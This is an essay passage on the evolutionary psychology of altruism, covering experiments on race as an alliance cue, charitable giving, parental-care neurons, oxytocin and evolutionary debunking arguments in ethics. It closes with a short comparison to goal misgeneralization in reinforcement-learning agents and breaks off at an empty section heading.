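In *Making sense of domain specificity*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) define a domain as a subject matter and argue that a mechanism can be specific to one through its inputs, its processing or its outputs. The supposed mechanism for detecting cheats has specialised processing but varied inputs, because people can cheat over money, school places or the use of a car. Parental care may be specific mainly through its outputs, since a face, a cry or a newspaper story can trigger it but the result is always an urge to look after someone. A specialised mechanism also need not be innate, since expertise in chess is learned but specific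 to chess.

The distinction between proper and actual domains needs a mechanism whose response has a selected function, but not a mind with many specialised mechanisms. Margolis and Laurence note that the distinction assumes the mechanisms in question are typically adaptations. Adaptationism is separate from functional specialisation in Nettle and Scott-Phillips's list of the core commitments of evolutionary psychology, which runs from least to most distinctive: mechanism, interactionism, functionalism, adaptationism and functional specialisation. A selected function and a reliance on cues are enough to explain false positives and false negatives, why frequent false alarms can be worthwhile, and how cuckoos exploit their hosts.

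Some other claims require more modularity. If people stay generous after learning that they will never meet a partner again, that knowledge does not fully control the motive. Kin altruism has a proper domain of its own only if it is at least partly separate from other altruistic motives.

### One altruistic motive or several?

Mechanisms have parts within parts, so there may be no single correct number of altruistic mechanisms. Pietraszewski and Wertz add that mechanisms can share parts, much as people use the same saws to make chairs and canoes. A more useful question is therefore which parts parental care, kin altruism and reciprocity share.

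These motives seem to respond to different cues. Infant features and signs of need trigger care, a shared childhood affects kin altruism, and the prospect of future dealings affects reciprocity. Their effects also differ. The kinship index, if it exists, affects sexual aversion as well as helping, while unfairness makes people want to punish. But someone with one free evening may have to choose between helping a sick niece, a friend who is moving house and a charity for strangers, and must somehow compare the three. Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues have proposed that the mind computes how much weight to give each person's welfare relative to one's own, and that kinship and the value of cooperation both affect this weight.

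The most likely arrangement is therefore several ways of detecting whom to help and at least one shared way of weighing their interests, but the evidence is thin. *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?* argues that behavioural data can't distinguish between possible architectures. Brain scans can't easily distinguish between them either, since an area once thought to be only for recognising faces also responds to cars and birds. Studies of brain damage give some evidence of shared parts, since people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange tend to have other social difficulties too.

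If the motives share a way of weighing interests, a single act can be partly a misfire. Suppose a woman helps her stepbrother whenever his benefit, multiplied by the weight she gives his welfare, exceeds her cost. Friendship contributes 0.2 to that weight, and a mistaken estimate of kinship adds 0.3. She would do a favour that gives him 10 units and costs her 4, because 0.5 × 10 is 5. With friendship alone, the result would be only 2, so she would not do it without the misfire. If the favour cost her 1 unit, friendship alone would be enough.

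Behavioural experiments might still narrow the possibilities. If the motives share a single weight, giving a partner in an ultimatum game a more infant-like face should make people accept lower offers, because they care more about the partner's welfare. If the motives are entirely separate, people should feel more tenderness toward the partner but resent a low offer just as much. Experimenters would have to check that the altered face didn't make the offer seem less deliberate.

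## Can motives be predicted or redirected outside their original domain?

Ewes drive away unfamiliar young, while mother rats usually accept them. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the proper domain of maternal care, which is much the same in both species. How an animal responds to something new depends on how it picks out members of the proper domain.

### What a prediction needs

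To predict what a motive will respond to, we need to know its cues and the weight of each one. Suppose the urge to pick something up equals 0.7 times how infant-like its face is plus 0.3 times how much it cries, with both cues measured from 0 to 1. A silent doll with a perfect baby face scores 0.7, and a faceless cushion that plays a recording of crying scores 0.3. If the weights were reversed, people would rather pick up the cushion. A real crying baby scores 1 under either weighting, so we couldn't discover the weights by watching people with crying babies. To learn which cue matters more, we need cases where the two don't occur together.

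The response to a stronger cue may also be hard to predict. Glocker and colleagues kept their altered faces within the normal range for infants, so their results don't show whether doubling the size of a baby's eyes would make the baby look more appealing or grotesque. Some responses keep growing when the cue goes beyond its natural range, as with supernormal stimuli and peak shift, but others may level off or reverse.

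Finally, we need to know how far belief and feedback can change what triggers a motive. Experience changed what the great tits near Cambridge treated as a wasp, whereas knowing that a puppy is a dog doesn't stop people from feeling tender toward it. Even if we predict a motive correctly, we may not predict behaviour, because custom, expense and other motives also affect what people do.

The proper domain can still help researchers decide what to test. It indicates which cues would have been reliable in ancestral environments. It also indicates which present-day categories selection can't have favoured noticing, and one well-known series of experiments began with an argument of this kind.

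### Race as a cue to alliance

By 2001, psychologists had found that people note a stranger's race, sex and age, apparently automatically. In two decades of trying, they had not found a situation in which people ignored race. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) argued that race differs from sex and age because selection can't have favoured a mechanism for noticing it. Ancestral foragers travelled on foot and rarely moved their homes more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race.

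Our ancestors needed to know who was on whose side, between bands and within them. Alliances change, and people often can't see the behaviour that reveals them. A mechanism for tracking alliances should therefore learn which observable features go with them locally, such as dress or dialect, and stop using those that are no longer informative. Where friendships and neighbourhoods divide along racial lines, skin colour would be one of these features. In Sperber's terms, the mechanism's proper domain is alliances, and racial groups enter its actual domain because people have learned to use race as a cue.

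This mechanism sorts people but does not itself motivate action. Sorting still affects motives, because people tend to favour their own group even when an experimenter forms the groups at random.

Kurzban and colleagues predicted that people would sort others less by race when race no longer indicated who was allied with whom but something else did. Sorting by sex should change much less, because knowing someone's sex was useful to our ancestors for many reasons besides alliances.

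To test this without revealing what they were measuring, the researchers used memory errors. Students looked at photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had fought the season before, with two black and two white players on each team. The students read 24 statements from an argument between the teams, each beside a photograph of the man who had supposedly made it. After spending a minute on another task, they took a surprise test of who had said what. People make many mistakes in this test, and they tend to confuse men they have sorted into the same group, whether by race or by team.

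Some types of error could be made in more ways than others. Of the seven wrong photographs, one shows a teammate of the speaker's race, two show teammates of the other race, two show opponents of the speaker's race, and two show opponents of the other race. The researchers therefore halved the count for every type of error except the first. For example, someone who makes 14 errors by guessing at random will on average choose the same-race teammate twice and make each of the other types of error four times. After halving, every count is 2, so same-race and different-race errors each total four, and the difference of zero correctly indicates no sorting by race. The researchers expressed the strength of sorting across all participants as an effect size, r, between 0 and 1.

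When all the players wore the same colour, students could work out the teams only from what the players said. The students sorted the players strongly by race (0.67) and weakly by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. With photographs of different men, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was too weak to distinguish from zero.

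Other students saw teams of men and women instead. Sorting by sex fell only from 0.91 to 0.84 when the researchers added team colours, and sorting by team was about as strong as before. People can evidently keep track of two categories at once, so limited attention doesn't explain why sorting by race weakened.

### Repeating and repairing the experiment

The fall was smaller when other researchers repeated the experiment. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, published their plan in advance and tested 463 Americans online. Sorting by race fell from 0.53 to 0.40 when the teams wore different shirts, so it was far from erased. The effect size for the change was 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments, and a Bayesian analysis favoured a real reduction over no change by less than two to one. Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020),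 in *A Meta-Analysis of the “Erasing Race” Effect in the United States*, pooled nine American results and found an effect size of 0.137.

The original design also had a flaw, which went unnoticed through more than a thousand citations according to Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*. Both groups of students saw racially mixed teams, and only the shirts differed. To test whether mixed alliances reduce sorting by race, researchers have to compare them with a situation without alliances. Pietraszewski adds that the usual correction for error rates, including the halving, biases the estimates.

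*The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) reports earlier experiments that included the missing comparison, though with peaceful groups instead of rival teams. Students first saw eight men with no alliances among them. Sorting by race was 0.74 when all the men wore grey and 0.66 when half wore bright red and half bright yellow, a difference that chance could explain. A striking visual difference unrelated to alliances is therefore not enough to displace race. Other students read a friendly conversation between members of two charities, each with black and white members. Everyone wore grey, but sorting by race fell, sometimes to nothing, while sorting by sex didn't change. Race can therefore matter less even without a common enemy. *Constituents of political cognition* (Pietraszewski, 2015) also found a large fall when the speakers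 merely supported different political parties and participants saw no one cooperate.

For the 2021 paper, Pietraszewski tested rival teams with 396 students and an improved correction for error rates. Students in the comparison condition saw the same faces and shirt colours, and the speakers still talked about conflict, but nothing suggested that the speakers belonged to teams.

| What the students saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
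|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football (soccer) teams, no team colours during the memory test | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams, no team colours during the memory test | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, team colours visible during the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

The complete erasure in the last row may overstate the effect, because students who could see the shirts during the memory test could match a statement to a team without having sorted anyone beforehand. Pietraszewski included this condition to measure the effect of that shortcut, and thinks the true result lies between this one and those of the other two conditions, where sorting by race fell by about a third.

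The alliance hypothesis correctly predicted that sorting by race would fall, and fall more than sorting by sex, but it did not predict how large the drop would be. Kurzban and colleagues acknowledged that they had no basis for predicting how quickly people would abandon a familiar category, and the size of the drop has varied with details such as whether the shirts were visible.

They also concluded that race is "easily overwritten by new circumstances", which is more than single laboratory sessions can show. Pietraszewski and colleagues propose that people store an estimate of how well race predicts alliances in general and adjust it to the situation. Suppose race predicted who sided with whom in 700 of someone's first 1,000 relevant encounters. If it did so in four of the next eight, the overall figure would fall only from 70% to 69.8%. A large drop in sorting by race within minutes must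 therefore be an adjustment to the situation. Students who return to a campus where friendships follow race should soon sort by race again, and changing the general estimate would take long experience of mixed alliances.

The experiments also measured whom people confused in memory, not how they treated anyone. People must sort others by race to discriminate by race, but they can sort without discriminating. And if sorting by team replaces sorting by race, people may base favouritism on team shirts instead.

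### Changing what donors see

Charities change the cues for compassion when they put one child's face on an appeal instead of the number of people in need. If compassion evolved as a response to individuals in visible distress, the face should work better, because a number doesn't show anyone suffering.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this on a campus in Pennsylvania. They paid people $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some people saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read that she faced severe hunger. Others read about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the millions. In another experiment, they gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, but only $1.43 when her story included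 the same figures about hunger.

Psychologists call this preference for a particular person the identifiable victim effect. It became famous, but it has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found an effect of almost exactly zero. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues which reports that the effect also failed in field experiments. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found that campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe raised more when they were for what appeared to be larger groups of victims, after adjusting for the type of campaign and its description.

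The identified-victim effect may depend on the donor's mood. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021), identified victims received more than unidentified ones when donors were in a bad mood, but not when they were in a good one. In several studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child with a picture or story made people more emotional but no more willing to donate, so measuring only emotion would have wrongly suggested that the appeal was working.

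*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combines 21 systematic reviews, still lists emphasising individual beneficiaries among its best-supported suggestions. But the average effect across all the methods it covers was small (r = 0.08), and even that estimate was uncertain. Bekkers and colleagues warn that reviews based only on published studies probably overstate effects, because replications usually find weaker ones.

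According to Lake's report, the fundraising techniques supported by evidence are mostly practical, such as asking people directly or matching their donations. One supported technique does use a single victim. Fundraisers first ask donors what they would give to help one child, and then ask about the whole group. The technique may work because donors who have named an amount for one child feel they should give more for twenty, so it isn't clear evidence that one child evokes more compassion.

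A cue can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), in *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, studied an appeal to 105,000 donors. Mentioning fellow donors was meant to increase giving but reduced it by 33%. They think the mention probably reminded people of needs close to home, when the money was for needs abroad. In their online experiments, drawing attention to local needs reduced giving to an international cause, and drawing attention to global needs increased it. Predicting an appeal's effect therefore requires knowing what it will bring to mind, and a list of evolved triggers isn't enough to work that out.

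### Changing what people believe

Another approach is to leave the cues alone and tell people about their effect. Small and colleagues told some participants that people react more strongly to a specific victim than to statistics. These participants gave less to Rokia ($1.36) but no more to the millions ($1.26), so the average gift across both appeals fell from $2.00 to $1.31. This result is also uncertain, because the original preference for Rokia hasn't replicated.

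Thinking harder can sometimes make people more generous. Small and colleagues cite an experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which participants decided whether people with AIDS should get subsidised treatment. When participants were distracted by a second task, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients whom they blamed for their infection than other patients. With full attention, liberals helped both groups equally, while conservatives still favoured the patients they didn't blame. So reflection led participants to help people who attracted less sympathy, but apparently only when their values supported doing so.

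Beliefs about a charity's effectiveness seem to influence giving less than one would expect. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined many studies and found that people who consider a charity effective give more to it, with a correlation of 0.42. In experiments that changed how effective a charity appeared, the effect on giving was only 0.03. People may think well of a charity because they already support it. However, the results varied a lot between studies, and Lake's report lists low overheads among the things that reliably attract donors.

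Empathy training tries to change people's perspective more generally, by teaching them to imagine what others are going through. But *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) reviews evidence that people empathize more readily with family and friends than with strangers, and with people who resemble them than with people who don't. Suppose someone's concern is 8 for a friend and 2 for a stranger abroad. Training that raises all concern by half makes these 12 and 3, so the gap grows from 6 to 9. If both need help at the same time, the friend is even more likely to get it.

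To redirect empathy, training would have to change who triggers it, not just how strongly people feel. A good trial would compare empathy training with another course and record what people did for distant strangers several months later. Asking them how much they cared would not be enough, because a picture of a child can increase emotion without increasing donations.

### Acting on the brain

Researchers can act directly on the neurons involved in parental care in mice. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. After mating and living with a female, they carry stray pups back to the nest, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* (2021). The pups look and smell the same as before, so the change must be in the males.

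In 2014 Wu and colleagues identified some of the neurons responsible for parental behaviour in mice. These neurons are in the medial preoptic area, near the base of the brain, and make a signalling molecule called galanin. According to the summary in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (2024), destroying them severely impaired parental behaviour in both sexes, and activating them with light stopped virgin males from attacking pups. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* (2020) confirmed that activating the neurons can make males behave parentally, and found that prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in milk production, excited 11 of the 13 galanin neurons recorded.

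The researchers changed the neurons and then saw the behaviour change, which is much stronger evidence of cause than a brain scan of mothers looking at photographs. The experiment also shows that people can produce a misfire deliberately. These males had never mated, so the pups they tolerated or cared for were not their own. If the proper domain of paternal care in mice is a male's own offspring, those pups were outside it.

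Researchers could test whether stimulated males also retrieve a pup-sized toy. If they do, the stimulation widens the actual domain, much as isolation seems to have done for Tinbergen's captive birds. If they don't, the stimulation only changes their response to pups.

Intervening in the medial preoptic area is likely to have side effects, because the area has many functions. Galanin neurons in the wider preoptic area are also involved in sleep, although different groups of them may have different roles. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* (2025) reports that the medial part helps to regulate body temperature, aggression and reproduction. It also reports that damage there reduced most maternal behaviours but not those involved in feeding the young. Even a large intervention may therefore change only part of parental care.

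How long the change lasts depends on the method. Destroyed neurons don't grow back, while stimulation with light works only while the light is on. Neither method could be used on people merely to make them kinder. Nobody knows whether activating the corresponding neurons in humans would have a similar effect.

Oxytocin is much easier to give to people, because they can take it as a nasal spray. The hormone has roles in birth and breastfeeding. A famous experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that it also makes people more trusting. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022), six studies had failed to replicate this finding by 2015. The original paper's senior author then joined a large replication with a plan registered in advance, which concluded in 2020 that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

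A narrower claim is that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* (2014) describes experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues in which oxytocin increased cooperation within groups and defensive aggression toward competing ones. Most of the bias came from favouring insiders, not from treating outsiders worse. On this account, the spray would strengthen generosity without extending it to strangers. But the same article cites one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when their groups weren't competing.

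Results for the body's own oxytocin are also mixed. Terris, Beavin and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, took blood from 399 people before and after a task that drew attention to their group. Those whose oxytocin rose made similar ultimatum-game offers to insiders and outsiders, but a bias toward insiders remained in a one-sided transfer of money. The researchers measured oxytocin rather than administering it, so something else about these people could explain their similar offers.

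Perhaps oxytocin strengthens whatever reaction a situation already provokes. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* (2022) gives initial evidence that it may increase trust when an encounter between people of different races goes well and worsen the reaction when the encounter ends in rejection. A person's own hormones may matter too, since Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024) linked oxytocin's effect to changes in testosterone in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*. Such explanations can fit almost any result unless researchers specify beforehand which people will become more generous and when. Proposals for moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to make people behave better, can't yet rely on oxytocin.

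### When one cue feeds two motives

Changing a cue can also affect motives that nobody meant to change. If the kinship index exists, growing up together should make unrelated children more willing to help each other and less attracted to each other as adults. If two feuding clans raised their children in a shared nursery, the next generation might do more favours across clans but intermarry less, even though marriage is a common way to make peace. Calling the children brothers and sisters would probably have a weaker effect on both helping and attraction, since kin terms alone don't seem to raise the index.

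Paying the children to help each other would make helping more worthwhile without giving them new evidence of kinship, so it shouldn't affect attraction. Changing a single motive, or the rewards for a single behaviour, can therefore have fewer side effects than changing a cue that several motives share. Payments can also stop, so their effect may end sooner than that of a shared childhood, which can't be undone.

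Cues to alliance may have a similar double effect. If a teacher puts a racially mixed class in matching shirts, the pupils may pay less attention to race and help their classmates more. But the shirts also mark everyone else as an outsider, and people readily discriminate against outsiders even when the groups are arbitrary. To find out whether the shirts had made the pupils kinder or only changed whom they favoured, the teacher would have to watch how they treated other classes.

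## Does a motive's evolutionary origin tell us whether to follow it?

The biologist Richard Dawkins welcomes compassion for strangers even though he calls it a misfire. In a passage from *The God Delusion* that appears online as *Extract 11* (2011), he suggests a version of the big mistake hypothesis, in which old rules of thumb for helping relatives and people likely to return help now make city dwellers kind to strangers too. He compares this with sexual desire and calls both misfirings "blessed, precious mistakes". A couple using contraception may know that desire evolved because it led to children, but they want each other no less.

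Calling generosity to strangers a misfire doesn't count against it, even if the label is accurate, because "proper" means different things in biology and in morality. What selection shaped a motive to respond to may differ from what people ought to respond to. Most people admire adopting an unrelated child, though it may fall outside the proper domain of parental care. Selection may have favoured hostility toward rival bands, but that doesn't make the hostility morally better.

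Something is not good merely because evolution favours it, though people have long been tempted to think it is. Soon after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Darwin told a friend that a newspaper had joked that he had proved "might is right". Social Darwinists later argued in earnest that the state should not protect the poor, because this would interfere with natural selection. As the philosopher Peter Singer points out in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), they still needed a moral argument that interfering with natural selection is wrong. Dawkins was mortified to read that *The Selfish Gene* had similarly inspired Jeff Skilling, who ran the disgraced company Enron.

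### The debunking argument

Evolution might still matter indirectly, by weakening the reasons people have for their moral beliefs. If someone decided what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief might happen to be true, but they would have no reason to keep it once they remembered the coin. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the evolutionary version of this thought in premises. Applied to parental duty, it runs:

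1. People believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers because this seems obvious to them, and evolution explains why it does.
2. Evolution does not track moral truth, so it would have made this seem obvious whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore, people are not justified in believing it.

The second premise depends on a contrast with perception. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* describes the worry that evolution shaped our values, as it shaped our eyes and ears, but without tending to make our values accurate. An ancestor who misjudged where a cliff ended might have fallen off it, so selection favoured seeing cliffs where they were. But an ancestor who cared for her children left more descendants than one who neglected them, whether or not she had a duty to care for them.

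Debunking a belief removes support for it but does not show that it is false, let alone that the opposite is true. The belief may also have other support. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but he had good reasons for believing in relativity. The debunking argument is strongest when people have no further reasons to give, as when they say simply that pain is bad.

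Kahane adds that an intuition need not be an adaptation for the argument to apply. If it had spread by chance, its connection with moral truth would be even weaker. The same seems to be true of by-products. So neither concern for strangers, which is a misfire, nor love of one's own child, which is an adaptation, is exempt from the argument because of its origin.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) applies this reasoning to all values. Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. People in very different cultures tend to think they should return kindness and have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers. Hardly anyone thinks they should harm those who help them. Selection explains this pattern well, since people who attacked their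 children and benefactors would have left few descendants.

Street argues that selection shaped our moral opinions indirectly, not that genes determine them. Selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its offspring calls for a response, and the ability to reflect on these tendencies came much later. But if the tendencies had been different, our considered opinions would probably have differed too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept these males as mates. If humans had evolved like lions, stepfathers might see nothing wrong with infanticide.

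Realists have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Realists could reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection only tests some values against others, so if most values are mistaken, the ones used to test the others probably are too.

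Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that moral beliefs spread because they made our ancestors act in ways that helped them reproduce. The belief that they should feed their children makes people feed them, just as a reflex makes people pull their hand away from a hot surface. On her account, adding that the belief was true does not help explain why it spread.

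Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable ultimately depends on what people value. On this view, a father need not worry that evolution gave him his love for his children, because there is no independent truth about value that his love could fail to match. The philosopher Richard Joyce used a similar argument to defend scepticism about morality, but he thinks people may have practical reasons to keep it as a useful fiction. Even these sweeping debunking arguments give parents little reason to behave differently.

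### Singer's selective argument

Singer, by contrast, thinks that learning where our intuitions come from should change what we do. His book *The Expanding Circle* (1981) opens with a passage by the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described benevolence spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Singer argues that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's community, and developed into an ethic that people consciously choose. He says that "reason can master our genes" and take people further than their inherited sympathies would.

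In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer uses the origins of intuitions to decide which ones to trust. Most people say they should divert a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but should not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and colleagues found that people had more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when they considered hands-on harms like the push. Those who approved of such harms took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

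Greene suggested an evolutionary explanation for why people react differently to pushing a stranger and throwing a switch. Our ancestors could push and hit each other, but nobody could kill with a railway switch until about two hundred years ago. Pushing, unlike throwing a switch, therefore meets the input conditions of an old aversion to violence. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that if it is right to throw the switch, it is right to push the stranger.

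The evolutionary explanation supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. If killings that lack the old cues don't trigger the aversion, one could equally conclude that people should be more reluctant to throw the switch. Singer prefers the other conclusion because five deaths are worse than one, a "rational intuition" that he says doesn't seem to come from our evolutionary past. He thinks impartial concern must have a different source because selection would not have favoured love of humanity as a whole.

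De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use the same contrast to defend impartiality against Street in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why some people come to believe that everyone's good matters equally. They conclude that the evolutionary explanation undermines belief in partiality but not belief in impartiality.

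### Why selective debunking spreads

It is hard to keep the argument from discrediting more than Singer wants. Greene asked whether people can in good conscience ignore faraway children merely because an accident of evolution made people emotionally insensitive to them. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why people care about nearby children. Someone who distrusts every motive that evolution explains could therefore stop caring about both. They could not fall back on self-interest either, because evolution explains it at least as easily.

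Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own garden. A neighbour could point out that his garden isn't special, so if he should count any grass, he should count all of it. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if evolution undermines the belief that we should help anyone at all, we can't restore it by arguing that the help should extend to everyone.

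Singer's best-known argument for helping distant people starts, as *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) explains, from the claim that a man who passes a drowning child should save the child even if he gets his suit muddy. Singer derives from this a general principle about preventing harm, and from that principle a duty to give to famine relief. The first step appeals to concern for a child in plain sight, which is the kind of concern that evolution explains.

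The belief that everyone's good matters equally also doesn't specify what is good for anyone. *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) points out that utilitarians, who want to maximise everyone's well-being, have to add that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. As Street observes, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to debunk a belief, utilitarians should give up this one too. They might then have no account of what it means to treat people well, even if they still believed in treating everyone equally.

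Kahane considers several replies and finds that each also supports the belief that parents should favour their own children. Utilitarians could say that the belief that suffering is bad survives rational reflection, but many parents would say the same about their belief in special duties to their children. The philosopher Knut Skarsaune suggested that if pain really is bad, selection happened to lead us to the truth by making us think so. The same reasoning applies if parents really do owe more to their own children. Rejecting realism would also save both beliefs.

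A more promising reply is that people can perhaps tell that pain is bad simply by feeling it, while no feeling shows that one child matters more than another. This would give a reason to treat the two beliefs differently. Kahane answers that people learn what pain is like by feeling it, but that it is much less clear how the feeling could reveal an objective reason to prevent pain. Even if the reply works, it separates impartiality from partiality by appealing to the experience of pain, not to the evolutionary argument.

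Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, returns to the dispute and also denies that impartiality has a special advantage. If utilitarians may call their principle self-evident, so may parents who believe they owe more to their own children, and Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would side with the parents. Crisp has nevertheless become more doubtful about self-interest, partly because he questions whether there is a lasting self. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason and another whose inhabitants readily sacrifice their own good for others, and he doubts the first group's rationality more. The comparison has some force, but it doesn't depend on how either species evolved.

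### One's own child and a distant child

Suppose a mother can spend £50 on swimming lessons for her daughter or on medical treatment for a child in another country. Her daughter is in the proper domain of parental care, and the other child is arguably outside it. These facts don't determine which she should choose. If she discounts her love for her daughter because evolution explains it, she should also discount her pity for the other child, which probably depends on some of the same mechanisms. If she ignores the other child because that child is outside the proper domain, she confuses the biological sense of "proper" with the moral one.

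The point is clearer if her daughter is adopted, because then the daughter may not be in the proper domain either. It would be very strange if what this mother owed her daughter depended on how often people a hundred thousand years ago got something in return for looking after unrelated babies.

The relevant considerations seem to be about the present. The daughter depends on her mother, who has taken responsibility for her, while the other child may need the money far more. Someone who thinks that everyone matters equally can still value parental devotion, because children generally do better when particular adults are devoted to them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that special duties to one's children might have a justification like this, as long as it doesn't rest merely on how strongly parents feel.

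Knowing how a motive works can still help people correct mistakes by their own standards. Suppose the mother decides to help whichever distant child is most in need, then notices that she keeps choosing the ones with the biggest eyes. Big eyes are a cue for parental care, but they don't indicate which child needs the most help, so she has good reason to ignore them. She can conclude this without settling whether moral truths exist.

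### Should people change their motives?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology is "unfit for the future". In their view, it evolved to serve small cooperative groups that competed for resources, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. These limits matter more now that a few people could kill millions with a biological weapon and slowing climate change requires billions to cooperate. Persson and Savulescu therefore support moral enhancement, by biomedical means if necessary, although no available drug reliably makes people care more about strangers.

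Critics object that the story about small warring groups goes beyond the evidence. Archaeologists have not found signs of widespread violence between groups before farming, and such violence may have become worthwhile only when there were herds and stored crops to seize. Some recent hunter-gatherers belong to social networks of well over a thousand people. When food supplies varied from place to place, getting on with the neighbours could have been more useful than fighting them. It is very uncertain how often our ancestors went to war, though the evidence doesn't show that they were peaceful.

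Favouring one's own group also need not involve hostility to others. Corr and colleagues (2015) and Yamagishi and Mifune (2016) found no correlation between how much people cooperated with their own group and how hostile they were to outsiders. Children usually prefer their own group without automatically disliking others. If the two tendencies are separate, a treatment might reduce hostility without affecting loyalty, which would strengthen the case for enhancement. But their separateness would also undermine the claim that evolution produced them together.

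Even a well-supported history would not show that these motives are hard to change. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept much of the story about competing groups but think hostility to outsiders depends on people's environment. They compare it to the protective armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect chemicals from predators. Threats such as scarcity and infectious disease might trigger hostility in a similar way, so prosperity and public health could reduce it without drugs. Cross-cultural research has cast doubt on these particular triggers, and people, unlike water fleas, can think about their reactions. Still, an evolved response can be easier to change than a cultural tradition of hatred, which can last for centuries.

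Which motives people call outdated often depends on their politics. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1979 that demands for a just distribution of wealth were left over from life in small bands and threatened the market economy. A socialist could equally call greed a leftover from times of scarcity and say it threatens the welfare state. Both would have to argue separately for the kind of society they want to protect.

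The case for enhancement doesn't depend on this history. If people today do too little about climate change or distant poverty, that is a reason to look for remedies, whatever their ancestors were like. The choice of remedy depends on what each would do. Suppose someone's concern is 10 for their own child and 1 for a distant child. One drug raises concern for the distant child to 5, and another lowers concern for their own child to 6. Both drugs reduce the gap from 9 to 5, but the second does so only by making the person a less devoted parent.

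## How close is the parallel with goal misgeneralization in AI?

In goal misgeneralization, an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. The male beetles that try to mate with beer bottles behave similarly. They are still good at finding large, brown, shiny objects, but many of those objects are now bottles.

AI systems can also fail in new situations for other reasons, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They studied an agent, a program that acts in an environment, which had to visit coloured spheres in a virtual world in an order that changed every time. The agent learned through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. It gained reward for visiting the right sphere next and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training,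 an expert player often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the expert.

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a player that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept its skills but used them to follow this player past every obstacle. It lost more and more reward and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

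The reward was correct, because the agent never earned anything for following. If the designers had rewarded it for staying close to the expert, following a bad guide would have earned a high reward, and the fault would have been in the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the two problems can be told apart by how much reward the system earns. A system with a badly specified reward does something unintended and earns a high reward, while a system whose goal has misgeneralized earns a low one.

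### The coin at the end of the level

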